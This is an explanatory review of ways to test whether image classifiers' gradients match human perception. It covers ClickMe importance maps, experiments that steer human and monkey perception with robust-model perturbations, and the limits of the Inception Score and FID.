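Averaging the players' marks gives an importance map, in which each pixel's value is the probability that a player marked it. ClickMe produced maps for 196,499 images and Clicktionary for 200. The two games' maps correlate strongly on the images they share. Players tended to mark the faces of animals, the front ends and wheels of cars, and the cockpits and wings of aeroplanes.

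The usual way to compare an importance map with a gradient map is Spearman rank correlation, which ignores the values themselves and asks whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order. Suppose a photograph of a dog has only five regions:

| Region | Players who marked it | Rank | Size of gradient | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 90% | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
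| Eye | 70% | 4 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Ear | 40% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Grass | 10% | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Sky | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With $n$ regions and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24}=0.8,$$

where $d$ is the difference in rank. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. Raising the eye's gradient from 50 to 500 would not change the result, so rescaling a map makes no difference, and one huge entry can't dominate. The price is that every pixel's rank counts equally. In the table, ranking the grass one place too high adds as much to the sum as ranking the muzzle one place too low, and in a typical photograph a large share of the pixels are background.

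### The noise ceiling and centre bias

People do not agree perfectly on which parts of a photograph matter, so no model can be expected to match their marks perfectly. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, estimated the limit for ClickMe by randomly splitting the players into two halves and correlating the halves' average maps. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean correlation was 0.66. They divided every model's correlation by this noise ceiling, so a model they describe as 38% aligned has a raw correlation of about 0.25. The ceiling is a low estimate because each half's average map is noisier than the average over all players, so a very good model could exceed 100%.

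Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so players usually mark the middle. Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into a single blob and, as a baseline, measured how well it matched each individual map. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested had gradients that matched the human maps better than this blob, which is the same for every photograph.

Comparing percentages based on different human ceilings can be very misleading. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 49 people describing photographs. They compared these with the attention weights of caption-writing models, which set how much each region of the photograph contributes to the next word. Their best model reached 89% of the human ceiling, which was the average correlation between one person and another. But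 that ceiling was only 0.272 in one task and 0.248 in the other, so the model's actual correlations were 0.24 and 0.22. These are about the same as the 0.25 that counts as 38% of the human ceiling on ClickMe.

Christian and colleagues also found that the better-aligned models had diffuse maps that hardly changed with the task. One group of people described the whole scene, and another described what someone in it was paying attention to. The two groups' average gaze maps correlated at 0.66. Each model's own maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75 for the best-aligned models and about 0.35 for models with more focused attention. A broad map that hardly changes with the task can evidently score higher on rank correlation than a more focused one. These maps show attention weights, not gradients, but a blurred gradient map could score higher in the same way.

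### More accurate networks match people less

Fel and colleagues used their ClickMe measure to compare 84 ImageNet classifiers. These ranged from older convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, to newer vision transformers, which divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another. Thirteen had been trained to withstand noise or adversarial examples. The best match to human maps was DenseNet121, a standard convolutional network, at 38% of the ceiling. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of images correctly, scored 22%, no better aligned than a network with 63% accuracy. The same trade-off appeared with the Clicktionary maps.

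In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 networks on 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a different answer, then correlated that change with the ClickMe map. A high correlation means that changing the network's answer requires altering the parts of the object people care about. The change is built up over several gradient steps, so it differs slightly from a gradient map.

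Across the networks, the correlation between accuracy and this kind of alignment was −0.53. A network with 79.0% accuracy had an alignment of 0.38, and the most accurate network, at 89.6%, had an alignment of −0.15, which means that attacks on it tended to fall outside the regions people had marked. More accurate networks were still harder to fool, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the size of the change needed. Some of the decline in alignment may be due to architecture, because attacks on vision transformers matched the human maps much less well than attacks on convolutional networks did.

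Linsley and colleagues also trained four robust networks. As expected, fooling them took large changes to the image, but these changes matched the ClickMe maps only moderately and often altered the background as much as the object. These results suggest that robustness and agreement with human importance maps are separate properties.

Stronger adversarial training also made almost no difference to how well gradient maps matched human gaze in one study of bird photographs. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compares gradient maps with maps of where people looked. The top 5% of pixels in each overlapped by 33.4% without adversarial training, 34.2% with a perturbation limit of 1 and 31.8% with a limit of 5.

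Robust models did better in a later analysis, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), which compared ClickMe maps with smoothed gradients from a large collection of networks. An adversarially trained ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variation. Alignment again dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which the researchers attributed to those networks' use of background textures, overall image statistics and printed labels.

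The 50% here is a share of variance, while the 38% for DenseNet121 was a share of a correlation ceiling, so the two figures cannot be compared to measure how much better the robust network was. The choice of networks and the smoothing may both have contributed to the change in which network ranked first. These studies suggest that a robust network can match human importance maps unusually well, but that adversarial training does not reliably produce this.

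### Training gradients to match human maps

If a network's gradients don't match the human maps, one can train them to. Fel and colleagues did this with a method they called the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|z\big(P_i(g)\big)^{+}-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+}\Big\|_2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_k\theta_k^2.$$

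Here, $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map for the same photograph. $P_i$ produces blurred, shrunken copies of a map at $N$ different scales, so the two maps can match on the rough region even if their details differ. The function $z$ shifts and rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign replaces negative values with 0, leaving only the regions above the map's average. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta_k$ small. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

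In the five-region example, the human map becomes (1.40, 0.82, 0, 0, 0) and the gradient map becomes (0, 1.98, 0, 0, 0). The penalty at this scale is the distance between them, 1.82. The network can reduce it by responding more to the muzzle and relatively less to the eye. The order of ear, grass and sky, which affected the rank correlation, has no effect on the penalty.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on ImageNet. They applied the penalty only to training images that had ClickMe maps, and tested the networks on other images. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two of the other networks also became more accurate, and the fourth gained alignment with little change in accuracy. The trade-off between accuracy and alignment is therefore not inevitable.

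Once a network has trained on ClickMe maps, a high ClickMe result is no longer independent evidence that its gradients are meaningful to people. In a separate, more demanding test, the same group showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against a scrambled background. People had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and press a button for "animal" or "not an animal". The researchers then gave the same pictures to the networks and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object appeared. Harmonized networks followed the human pattern more closely than their accuracy would have predicted, although they had not been trained to do so.

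Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that harmonizing also helped against attacks. Successful attacks on harmonized networks matched the ClickMe maps better than attacks on any other network. A harmonized ResNet50 could withstand changes with an average length of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained version, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

More recent work suggests that training on human maps does not improve every network. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a vision transformer's attention to match maps of where people looked, and trained a control on the same maps paired with the wrong photographs. This is a good way to rule out centre bias, since a network can still learn to favour the middle from mismatched maps. The network with correct maps matched human gaze better than the control did and lost no accuracy. But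 an equivalent procedure on a ResNet50 cut its correlation with human gaze from 0.39 to 0.11 and its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Fel and colleagues had improved both human alignment and accuracy in a ResNet50 using gradients and click maps, whereas Knights used GradCAM maps and gaze, so success seems to depend on the details of the method.

### What importance maps leave out

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses ClickMe, following the protocol of Fel and colleagues. But an importance map contains much less information than a gradient. It has one non-negative number per pixel, so a researcher has to reduce the gradient to the same form. If this discards the signs, a gradient that raises the score for "dog" and its exact opposite get the same result. Random speckle confined to the dog's face would also match the importance map well.

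A low result is ambiguous as well. Suppose a network recognises huskies partly by the snow behind them, and its gradient map clearly outlines the snow. A person would understand that map immediately and might learn something important from it, but it would match the ClickMe map poorly because players mark the husky's face.

Fel and colleagues ran the experiment with partly hidden objects because they distinguished where people find useful features from how people use them. Two observers can rely on the same part of a picture and reach different conclusions. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested predicted people's category choices no better than chance on deliberately difficult pictures, and a map of important regions could not have shown this.

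Most importantly, the marks show where people look for evidence, but not which change to the pixels would alter what they see. If 90% of players mark a dog's muzzle, the muzzle probably matters, but their clicks don't show whether it would have to become shorter, darker or rounder for people to see a cat.

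## Testing whether following the gradient changes what people see

Researchers can find out which changes to a picture matter to people by editing a photograph along a classifier's gradient and asking people what they see. If people report a cat when shown an edited photograph of a dog, following the gradient produced a change that leads both them and the classifier to classify the picture as a cat.

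### Steering and disruption rates

Suppose a researcher picks a target category $t$ and runs gradient ascent on a photograph $x$, keeping the total change $\delta_t$ within a length $\epsilon$. The steering rate is the probability that people then report the target:

$$T(\epsilon)=\Pr\big[\text{a person shown } x+\delta_t \text{ reports } t\big],\qquad \|\delta_t\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

The length $\|\delta_t\|_2$, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The steering rate is a curve, plotted as a function of this length, because almost any method can turn a dog into a cat if it is allowed to repaint the whole picture. Comparisons between models therefore only make sense at the same length.

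The steering rate doesn't require correct gradients for comparison, which photographs lack, because any edit that makes people report the target counts as a success. Like other results of gradient ascent, however, it provides little information about the gradient map at the original photograph.

Researchers also measure the disruption rate, which is how often people stop reporting the original category after an untargeted change that raises the loss. This is weaker evidence, because simply ruining the picture can also raise this rate. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify adversarially altered CIFAR-10 pictures, and that one participant described parts of objects blurring into the background.

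### Steering people between nine categories

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured both rates in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using ImageNet photographs from nine familiar categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

The researchers guided the changes with four versions of ResNet50, which had training budgets of 0 (a standard model), 1, 3 and 10. The budget is the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. For each photograph, the researchers used a guide model's gradients, without any input from human responses, to produce one change away from the original category and eight changes toward the other categories.

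The researchers recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each trial, a participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen for another 200, and then nine labelled buttons in random positions, with no time limit for answering. Some trials showed a plain blue circle or triangle instead. The researchers used these trials to measure how often each person pressed buttons at random, and corrected for it. Without the correction, someone who pressed a random button on 9% of trials would add about one percentage point to every category.

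They focused on changes up to a length of 30, which is about 8% of the brightness range if spread evenly over all pixel values. Random changes begin to impair human recognition only at about that length, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. The median distance between two natural images is about 132.

When the budget-3 model guided changes of length 30, about 90% of reports no longer named the original category. When the changes were aimed at a target category, about 60% of reports named it, and the budget-10 model did about as well. Random guessing among nine buttons would give 11%, which is a high baseline because someone who clearly sees a dog will rarely report a frog. Changes guided by the standard model barely disrupted people's reports and did not move them toward the target.

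A larger adversarial training budget did not always give better results. The steering rate passed 10% at a change length of 9 for the budget-3 model and 11 for the budget-10 model, while the budget-1 model required far larger changes. Changes made with the budget-10 model were also less disruptive than changes of the same length made with the budget-3 model.

In follow-up experiments, changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the disruption rate, so brief viewing does not explain the result. The starting picture mattered somewhat more. The steering rate at length 30 was 60% for the original photographs, 51% for pictures of the same categories from other sources, and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media.

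The steering rate was highest, at 70%, when the starting picture was random noise, although the resulting images were often unconvincing. Because the choice was forced, a participant who saw mostly static with a hint of a wing could press "bird" without seeing anything much like a bird. A high steering rate therefore does not guarantee a good picture. Automatic ratings of generated images are meant to measure picture quality.

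### How people compare with the model

A change tailored to one network exploits that network's particular weaknesses. Changes can't be tailored to a person in the same way, because nobody can compute a human observer's gradient. To compare networks with people more fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested each set of changes on a second network, which had the same training as the guide network but different random starting weights.

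For the budget-3 model, changes typically had to be about twice as large for people as for the second network to reach the same disruption rate. The gap was much larger for the standard model, whose changes fooled a second standard network but barely affected people.

Changes too subtle to notice may still affect people, despite the standard model's failure. Google DeepMind (2024) described experiments in which subtle adversarial perturbations systematically influenced human judgments. The researchers built these perturbations to fool several vision models at once, which may have removed the quirks of any single model. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the same work, puts the bias at 2–3% for a very small perturbation. An effect of that size would be hard to see on a scale where the budget-3 model reached 60%.

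### Why the test needs an image-blending baseline

The random changes show that people do not report new categories just because a picture has changed by a length of 30. They do not rule out a less interesting explanation for the steering result, that adding any visual content from the target category would have the same effect. If blending a photograph of a frog into a photograph of a dog made people report a frog just as often, the steering result could not be attributed to the gradient.

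Gaziv and colleagues tested this by blending each starting photograph with a random photograph from the target category and limiting the change to the same length. If $z$ is the target photograph, the blended picture is

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\frac{z-x}{\|z-x\|_2}.$$

Two photographs are typically 130 apart, so a change of length 30 moves the picture 30/130, or 23%, of the way to the target. The result is a dog with a faint frog showing through. People's reports of the target stayed at baseline for lengths up to 30 and passed 10% only at about 47, or 36% of the way.

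The comparison shows that the robust models' gradients concentrate the available change where it affects human recognition. It does not show that they do so optimally, because blending is a weak baseline that mostly changes the background. If the difference between two photographs is spread evenly over the image, a change of length 30 is enough to completely replace a patch of about 52 by 52 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Adding a small, well-placed frog's head might therefore work better than blending a faint frog into the whole image, but the experiment did not test edits of that kind.

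### Helping people see the correct category

If a robust model's gradients capture what makes a dog look like a dog to people, following them toward the correct category should make pictures easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a robust ResNet-50 and 16 types of animal. They made the task difficult by showing 62 people each picture for only 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% after changes of length 20 that increased the correct category's score.

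Three conventional tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more on average (lengths of 26, 43 and 106). This result complements the blending baseline by ruling out that the gradient merely makes pictures crisper.

The same researchers also used the enhanced pictures to teach beginners to distinguish four species of moth, exaggerating each species' features at first and gradually reducing the exaggeration. On new, unaltered photographs, these learners scored 58%, compared with 47% for learners who had trained on ordinary photographs and 25% for guessing. On four types of skin lesion, learners scored 45% after training with enhanced pictures and 38% after training with ordinary ones.

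But following the gradient can exaggerate typical features. Talbot and colleagues noted that large changes made pictures of harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs, hiding much of the variety a doctor would see.

### Steering neurons in monkeys

Experiments on macaque monkeys apply the same idea to the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. Researchers record how neurons respond to natural images and fit a model that predicts those responses from a neural network's internal signals. They then follow the model's gradient to make pictures that should raise or lower a neuron's activity, and show these pictures to the monkey. An early version, *Adversarially-trained artificial neurons are more robust than biological neurons* (2022), measured how sensitive individual recording sites were to small targeted changes.

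*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 that predicted neural responses to natural images about equally well. The researchers used each model to generate series of pictures meant to drive a neural site at 11 levels, from weak to strong. Across five sites in the first monkey, the average correlation between intended and actual activity was 0.86 for the robust model and 0.47 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extended the test to five macaques and ten networks, and again found that adversarially trained networks steered neurons most consistently.

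Two models can predict equally well and yet have very different gradients. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains this with linear regression. Suppose a neuron responds only to a feature $a$, which varies a lot between natural images (a standard deviation of 10), and ignores an independent feature $b$, which hardly varies (0.1). The true weights are (1, 0), but a model has learned (1, 5). This error adds a standard deviation of only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the model's predictions, so they still correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.999. But the model's gradient is (1, 5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the correct direction. Changing an image by following that gradient would mostly change $b$, which the neuron ignores.

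In this theory, features such as $b$ correspond to fine patterns that contribute little to the variation among natural images. The theory also suggests that good predictions don't guarantee good gradients, in classifiers as well as in models of neurons.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested whether a robust model could raise the activity of chosen neural sites without affecting neighbouring ones. In one monkey, they raised the activity of three sites, one at a time, by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations. A site's normal range, from lowest to highest, spans about 4. The model predicted fairly well which combinations of sites would be easy to drive, but it overestimated the size of the effects.

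Those changes were nearly invisible to the naked eye. Strong control over neurons therefore doesn't prove control over what an animal or a person sees, and these studies support the human experiments only indirectly. The computer tests in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025), which used models fitted to existing scans of human brains, also provide only indirect support. In those tests, small changes from robust models also affected other models' predictions, while changes from standard models did not.

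### Pictures on which robust models disagree

The steering experiments start from a photograph and follow a model's gradient. Reznik and colleagues created their 1,008 controversial stimuli, pictures that robust classifiers classify differently, without using gradients or having to stay near any photograph. They paired four classifiers in all six possible ways and chose two categories for each search, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier confidently chose the first category and the other confidently chose the second.

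Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture. They had no time limit, and also said how certain they were of their choice.

The four classifiers' agreement rates with people were 48.6–51.3% on the pictures made to set them against another classifier. The average of these rates, 50.0%, doesn't measure how good the classifiers are. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, every human answer agrees with exactly one of them, so their agreement rates must add up to 100% and average 50%.

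The experiment could have revealed a classifier that stood out from the others. In a simulation, the researchers replaced the human answers with artificial ones based on one classifier's category preferences, plus enough randomness to match the disagreement among real people. That classifier then agreed with the simulated people 85.5–87.9% of the time, depending on which of the four classifiers they used. The other three would average about 38% if each matched the simulated people on 14% of the pictures that compared it with the chosen classifier and on half of the pictures that compared it with another of the three.

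In the real data, people did not side with any classifier significantly more often than with another. The largest split in any pair was 57.9% to 42.1%. Guessing does not explain this result, because even on pictures that all ten judges put in the same category, the four classifiers agreed with people only 45.3–54.5% of the time.

Even so, a tie does not show how far the classifiers are from people in general. Two very good classifiers that made rare but different mistakes would also tie, because the search is for those mistakes. The 17 other robust classifiers are more informative, since nobody had designed the pictures to fool them. Their average agreement with individual people was 67.3%, against 81.3% between two people, and the best of them reached 73.2%. The more robust of these 17 classifiers did not agree with people significantly better.

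The 14-percentage-point gap is substantial, but it is probably larger than it would be for everyday photographs. The researchers selected pictures on which robust classifiers disagree, not ones on which people disagree, and these pictures are likely to be difficult for other robust classifiers too.

The comparison also included no standard models, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings a classifier closer to human perception or further from it. According to Reznik and colleagues, earlier experiments by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 found that when a robust model and a standard one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust model.

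### Shared directions and shared boundaries

A classifier's category boundary is the set of pictures on which two categories tie, and its gradient gives a direction for moving a picture toward or across that boundary. Steering succeeds if following the gradient also moves the picture across the human boundary, even if the two boundaries differ.

A simplified example can reproduce both results. Suppose pictures have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a person sees a cat when $x_1$ is positive and a dog when it is negative. Model A's cat-versus-dog score is $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$, and model B's is $0.6x_1-0.8x_2$. Each model's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the $x_1$ direction, the only one that affects what the person sees.

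| Picture $(x_1, x_2)$ | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (−1, 0) | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Moved 3 units along A's gradient (0.8, 2.4) | Cat | Cat | Dog |
| Moved 3 units along B's gradient (0.8, −2.4) | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Found by searching for disagreement (−0.8, 2.4) | Dog | Cat | Dog |

Following either model's gradient turns the dog into a cat for the person. As in the real experiment, the person needs a larger change than the model does. Model A's answer flips after 0.6 units and the person's after about 1.7. But on pictures where A and B disagree, spread evenly over both features, the person agrees with each model half the time. Each model gives the same answer for the second picture as for the fourth, while the person gives opposite answers. This is because both models use a feature that means nothing to the person, and that feature decides the answer on the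 pictures where the models disagree.

Reznik and colleagues offer a related explanation. Adversarial training only constrains a classifier's answers close to natural images, so its boundaries elsewhere can fall almost anywhere, and the controversial pictures did not have to lie close to natural images. This can only be part of the answer, because in the steering experiment the budget-3 model guided changes of length 30, ten times the length of the perturbations in its training, and these still changed what people saw in the intended direction. The model's gradients seem to stay useful far beyond the region where training guarantees stable answers.

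Another study also distinguishes whether gradients point in the right direction from whether a classifier's boundaries match people's. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used classifier gradients and a diffusion model to generate digits near the boundary between two categories, such as 3 and 7. They analysed answers from 246 people, and for close to 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits. But for VGG, a widely used network, the correlation between its uncertainty about a picture and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08, rising to 0.74 after further training on people's answers.

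The diffusion model helped make the pictures look like digits, so the first result is not due to the gradients alone. The low initial correlation may also partly reflect the choice of pictures, which were all meant to be ambiguous. The increase to 0.74 is still good evidence that a network can learn where people's boundaries lie if it trains on their answers.

Robust training did not make networks' decisions more like those of the monkey brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measures how similarly networks and recordings from monkey visual cortex lean toward one category or another on the same images. Nine robust networks had an average correlation of 0.27 with the recordings, slightly below that of standard networks. Robust networks can apparently be better at steering neurons without making more brain-like decisions.

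The explanation in terms of directions and boundaries is still an inference, because neither the steering study nor the study of controversial pictures ran both tests on the same classifiers. The training also differed between the studies. The four classifiers that Reznik's group set against each other were trained against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value, whereas the main guide models were trained with a limit on the perturbation's total length. Gaziv and colleagues found that models trained with a per-pixel limit steered people significantly less well, so the classifiers that failed to match human categories might also have been weaker guides.

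## Scoring images made by gradient ascent

Researchers judge the quality of images made by gradient ascent by generating thousands of them and computing a score for the whole set. The two standard scores are the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Both use Inception, a widely used ImageNet classifier, but they can give sharply conflicting results for the same images.

### From starting image to finished picture

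Santurkar and colleagues generated images with adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers, one for each dataset. For a target category $y$, the procedure in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* is as follows:

1. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training photographs of category $y$, and draw a random starting image $x_0$ from it. This image has the category's typical colours in roughly their usual arrangement.
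2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target category at the current image, $g_t=\nabla_x\mathcal L(x_t,y)$.
3. Take a step of fixed length $\eta$ against this gradient, which makes the target more probable: $x'=x_t-\eta\,g_t/\|g_t\|_2$.
4. If $x'$ is farther than $\epsilon$ from the starting image, pull it back to that distance: $x_{t+1}=x_0+\epsilon\,(x'-x_0)/\|x'-x_0\|_2$. Otherwise, keep $x_{t+1}=x'$.
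5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Santurkar's group described steps 2 to 4 only as projected gradient descent. This method usually divides the gradient by its length, and Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that step explicitly for their own experiments in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. Santurkar's group took 60 steps for each dataset, with a step length of 1 and a limit of 40 for ImageNet, and a step length of 0.5 and a limit of 30 for CIFAR-10. If the steps are normalised, the CIFAR-10 limit has no effect, because 60 steps of length 0.5 cannot move an image farther than 30.

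The finished picture depends on much more than the gradient's quality. Nothing after step 1 is random, so all the variety within a category comes from the starting images, which also supply much of the colour and layout. Step 3 does not use the gradient's length, so the ascent does not slow down as the target becomes likely. Only the limit and the number of steps stop it.

An example adapted from Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, shows why the stopping point matters. Suppose images have a single feature $x$, with a mean of −1 in one category and 1 in the other, and a variance of 2 in both. The best possible classifier gives the second category a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Starting from 0 and moving 0.5 at a time, gradient ascent reaches 1, the most typical value for the second category, in two steps, and the classifier is 73% confident there. The gradient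 points the right way at every step, but if the ascent continues for 20 steps, it reaches 10, a value that almost no real image has, with 99.995% confidence.

### The Inception Score

Inception gives each generated image $x$ a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Averaging these probabilities over all the images gives $p(y)$. The Inception Score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\left(\mathbb E_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right).$$

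The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much Inception's predicted probabilities for one image differ from its average probabilities. It tends to be large when Inception assigns a high probability to one category for each image and the images cover many categories. For images split equally between two categories, the Inception Score is 1 if Inception always assigns 50% to each category, 1.44 if it always assigns 90% to the right one, and 2 if it always assigns 100% to the right one.

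A generator can get the maximum Inception Score by producing only 1,000 different pictures, one for each category, if Inception is certain about all of them. For each picture, $p(y\mid x)$ is then 1 for the picture's own category and $p(y)$ is 1/1,000, so the sum is $\ln 1{,}000$ and the Inception Score is 1,000. More variety within each category would not raise the score. The formula also doesn't compare the pictures with real photographs, so they can score well without resembling any.

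According to Barratt and Sharma, the Inception Score originally gained support because it correlated well with people's ratings of how realistic generated CIFAR-10 images looked. But the score depends on which version of Inception is used. They scored the same 50,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs with three versions that had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, and got 11.2, 9.7 and 10.9.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

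FID compares generated images with real ones. Researchers run both collections through Inception and record each image's features, which are the values in one of the network's last layers. They then summarise each collection by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

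This is the squared distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. Lower is better, and two identical collections have an FID of 0. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID}=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 in both real and generated images, but a standard deviation of 1 in the real ones and 0.2 in the generated ones. Every generated image is then close to the average real image and might look good, but the FID is $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$ from lack of variety alone. A second generator with full variety but a mean of 0.8 would also have an FID of 0.64, so you can't tell from the FID alone which fault a collection has.

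### Better than BigGAN on one measure, far worse on the other

In 2019, BigGAN was a leading generator of ImageNet pictures. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. Santurkar and colleagues reported these Inception Scores for their robust classifiers, BigGAN and an older GAN:

| Dataset | Real training images | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
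|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the classifier's images beat BigGAN's, although the classifier was only 45% accurate. But their FID was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN.

Santurkar's group attributed the split to how the two systems make images. Gradient ascent produces essentially adversarial examples for the robust classifier, and adversarial examples made for one network often work on others. Inception is therefore likely to classify these images with very high confidence, which raises the Inception Score. BigGAN is trained to make images indistinguishable from real ones, which is closer to what FID measures.

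In the one-feature example, generated images can also score well on the equivalent of the Inception Score and poorly on FID. If half of them have a value of −10 and half a value of 10, the classifier is almost certain about all of them, and the equivalent of the Inception Score is almost exactly 2, the maximum. For real images, many of which are ambiguous, it is about 1.2. But the FID of the generated images is about 68, because real values rarely go beyond 4 in either direction.

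The explanation also fits the results on CIFAR-10, where the robust classifier scored worse than both GANs. Gradient ascent toward "cat" in a ten-category classifier doesn't favor images that Inception would confidently classify as a particular breed of cat. The Inception Score is also a doubtful measure for CIFAR-10 images. Barratt and Sharma found that the labels Inception most often predicted for real CIFAR-10 photographs included "threshing machine" and "milk can", although CIFAR-10 contains neither.

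Santurkar's comparison does not include the Inception Score of images made the same way with a standard classifier. Without this control, one cannot tell how much of the 259.0 came from features people would recognise and how much from patterns that happen to affect several networks at once.

### Rating one classifier's images with another

Using one ImageNet classifier to rate images optimised for another is partly circular. Barratt and Sharma showed an extreme case by running gradient ascent on Inception itself, cycling through the 1,000 categories. They got an Inception Score of 986 starting from random noise and 900 starting from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, although the GAN's pictures looked no more natural than before.

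Santurkar's group used a different network for the ascent, so their result is much less circular. A similar concern applies to generators that use noisy gradient ascent, known as Langevin dynamics. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) warned that this procedure inflates the Inception Score and urged researchers to compare models by FID alone.

The choice of settings can also make the evaluation circular. Barratt and Sharma argued that using a score to decide when to stop training, or which model to keep, indirectly optimises that score. Yin and colleagues did this by keeping the version of each network that had the best FID during training. They also searched for the best number of ascent steps for each network. Both practices are common ways to improve a generator's results, but they mean that the results measure what a classifier's gradients can produce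 after tuning.

Sometimes the network that scores the images is also the network being studied. *CounterFlow* (2026) evaluates altered images of handwritten digits, for which Inception's features are poorly suited, and computes their FID with the same classifier it uses in its other experiments. It bases its conclusions on comparisons between methods under one protocol, not on the absolute scores.

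### Critiques of FID and proposed replacements

FID is harder to inflate by accident than the Inception Score, but it also depends on a network that small image changes can fool. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) altered images to make FID both worse and better. They first changed each pixel value in ImageNet photographs by at most 1% of the brightness range, moving each photograph's Inception features as far as possible from the originals. The changes were imperceptible, but the FID between the original and altered photographs was 7,929. They then adjusted random noise images until each one's features matched those of a real photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05, far better than BigGAN's 7.4.

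These images are worst cases because Alfarra's group designed every change to attack Inception. Ordinary generators would not be expected to produce such images. Images made by gradient ascent on another classifier fall somewhere between these worst cases and ordinary generated images, because gradient ascent is also the standard way to attack a network.

Alfarra and colleagues also list older criticisms of FID, namely that it assumes features follow a normal distribution, depends on the number of images, and cannot detect a generator that has memorised its training data. The last is a particular problem for gradient ascent, because a researcher who started from real photographs of the target category and took no steps would get a nearly perfect FID without using the classifier's gradients.

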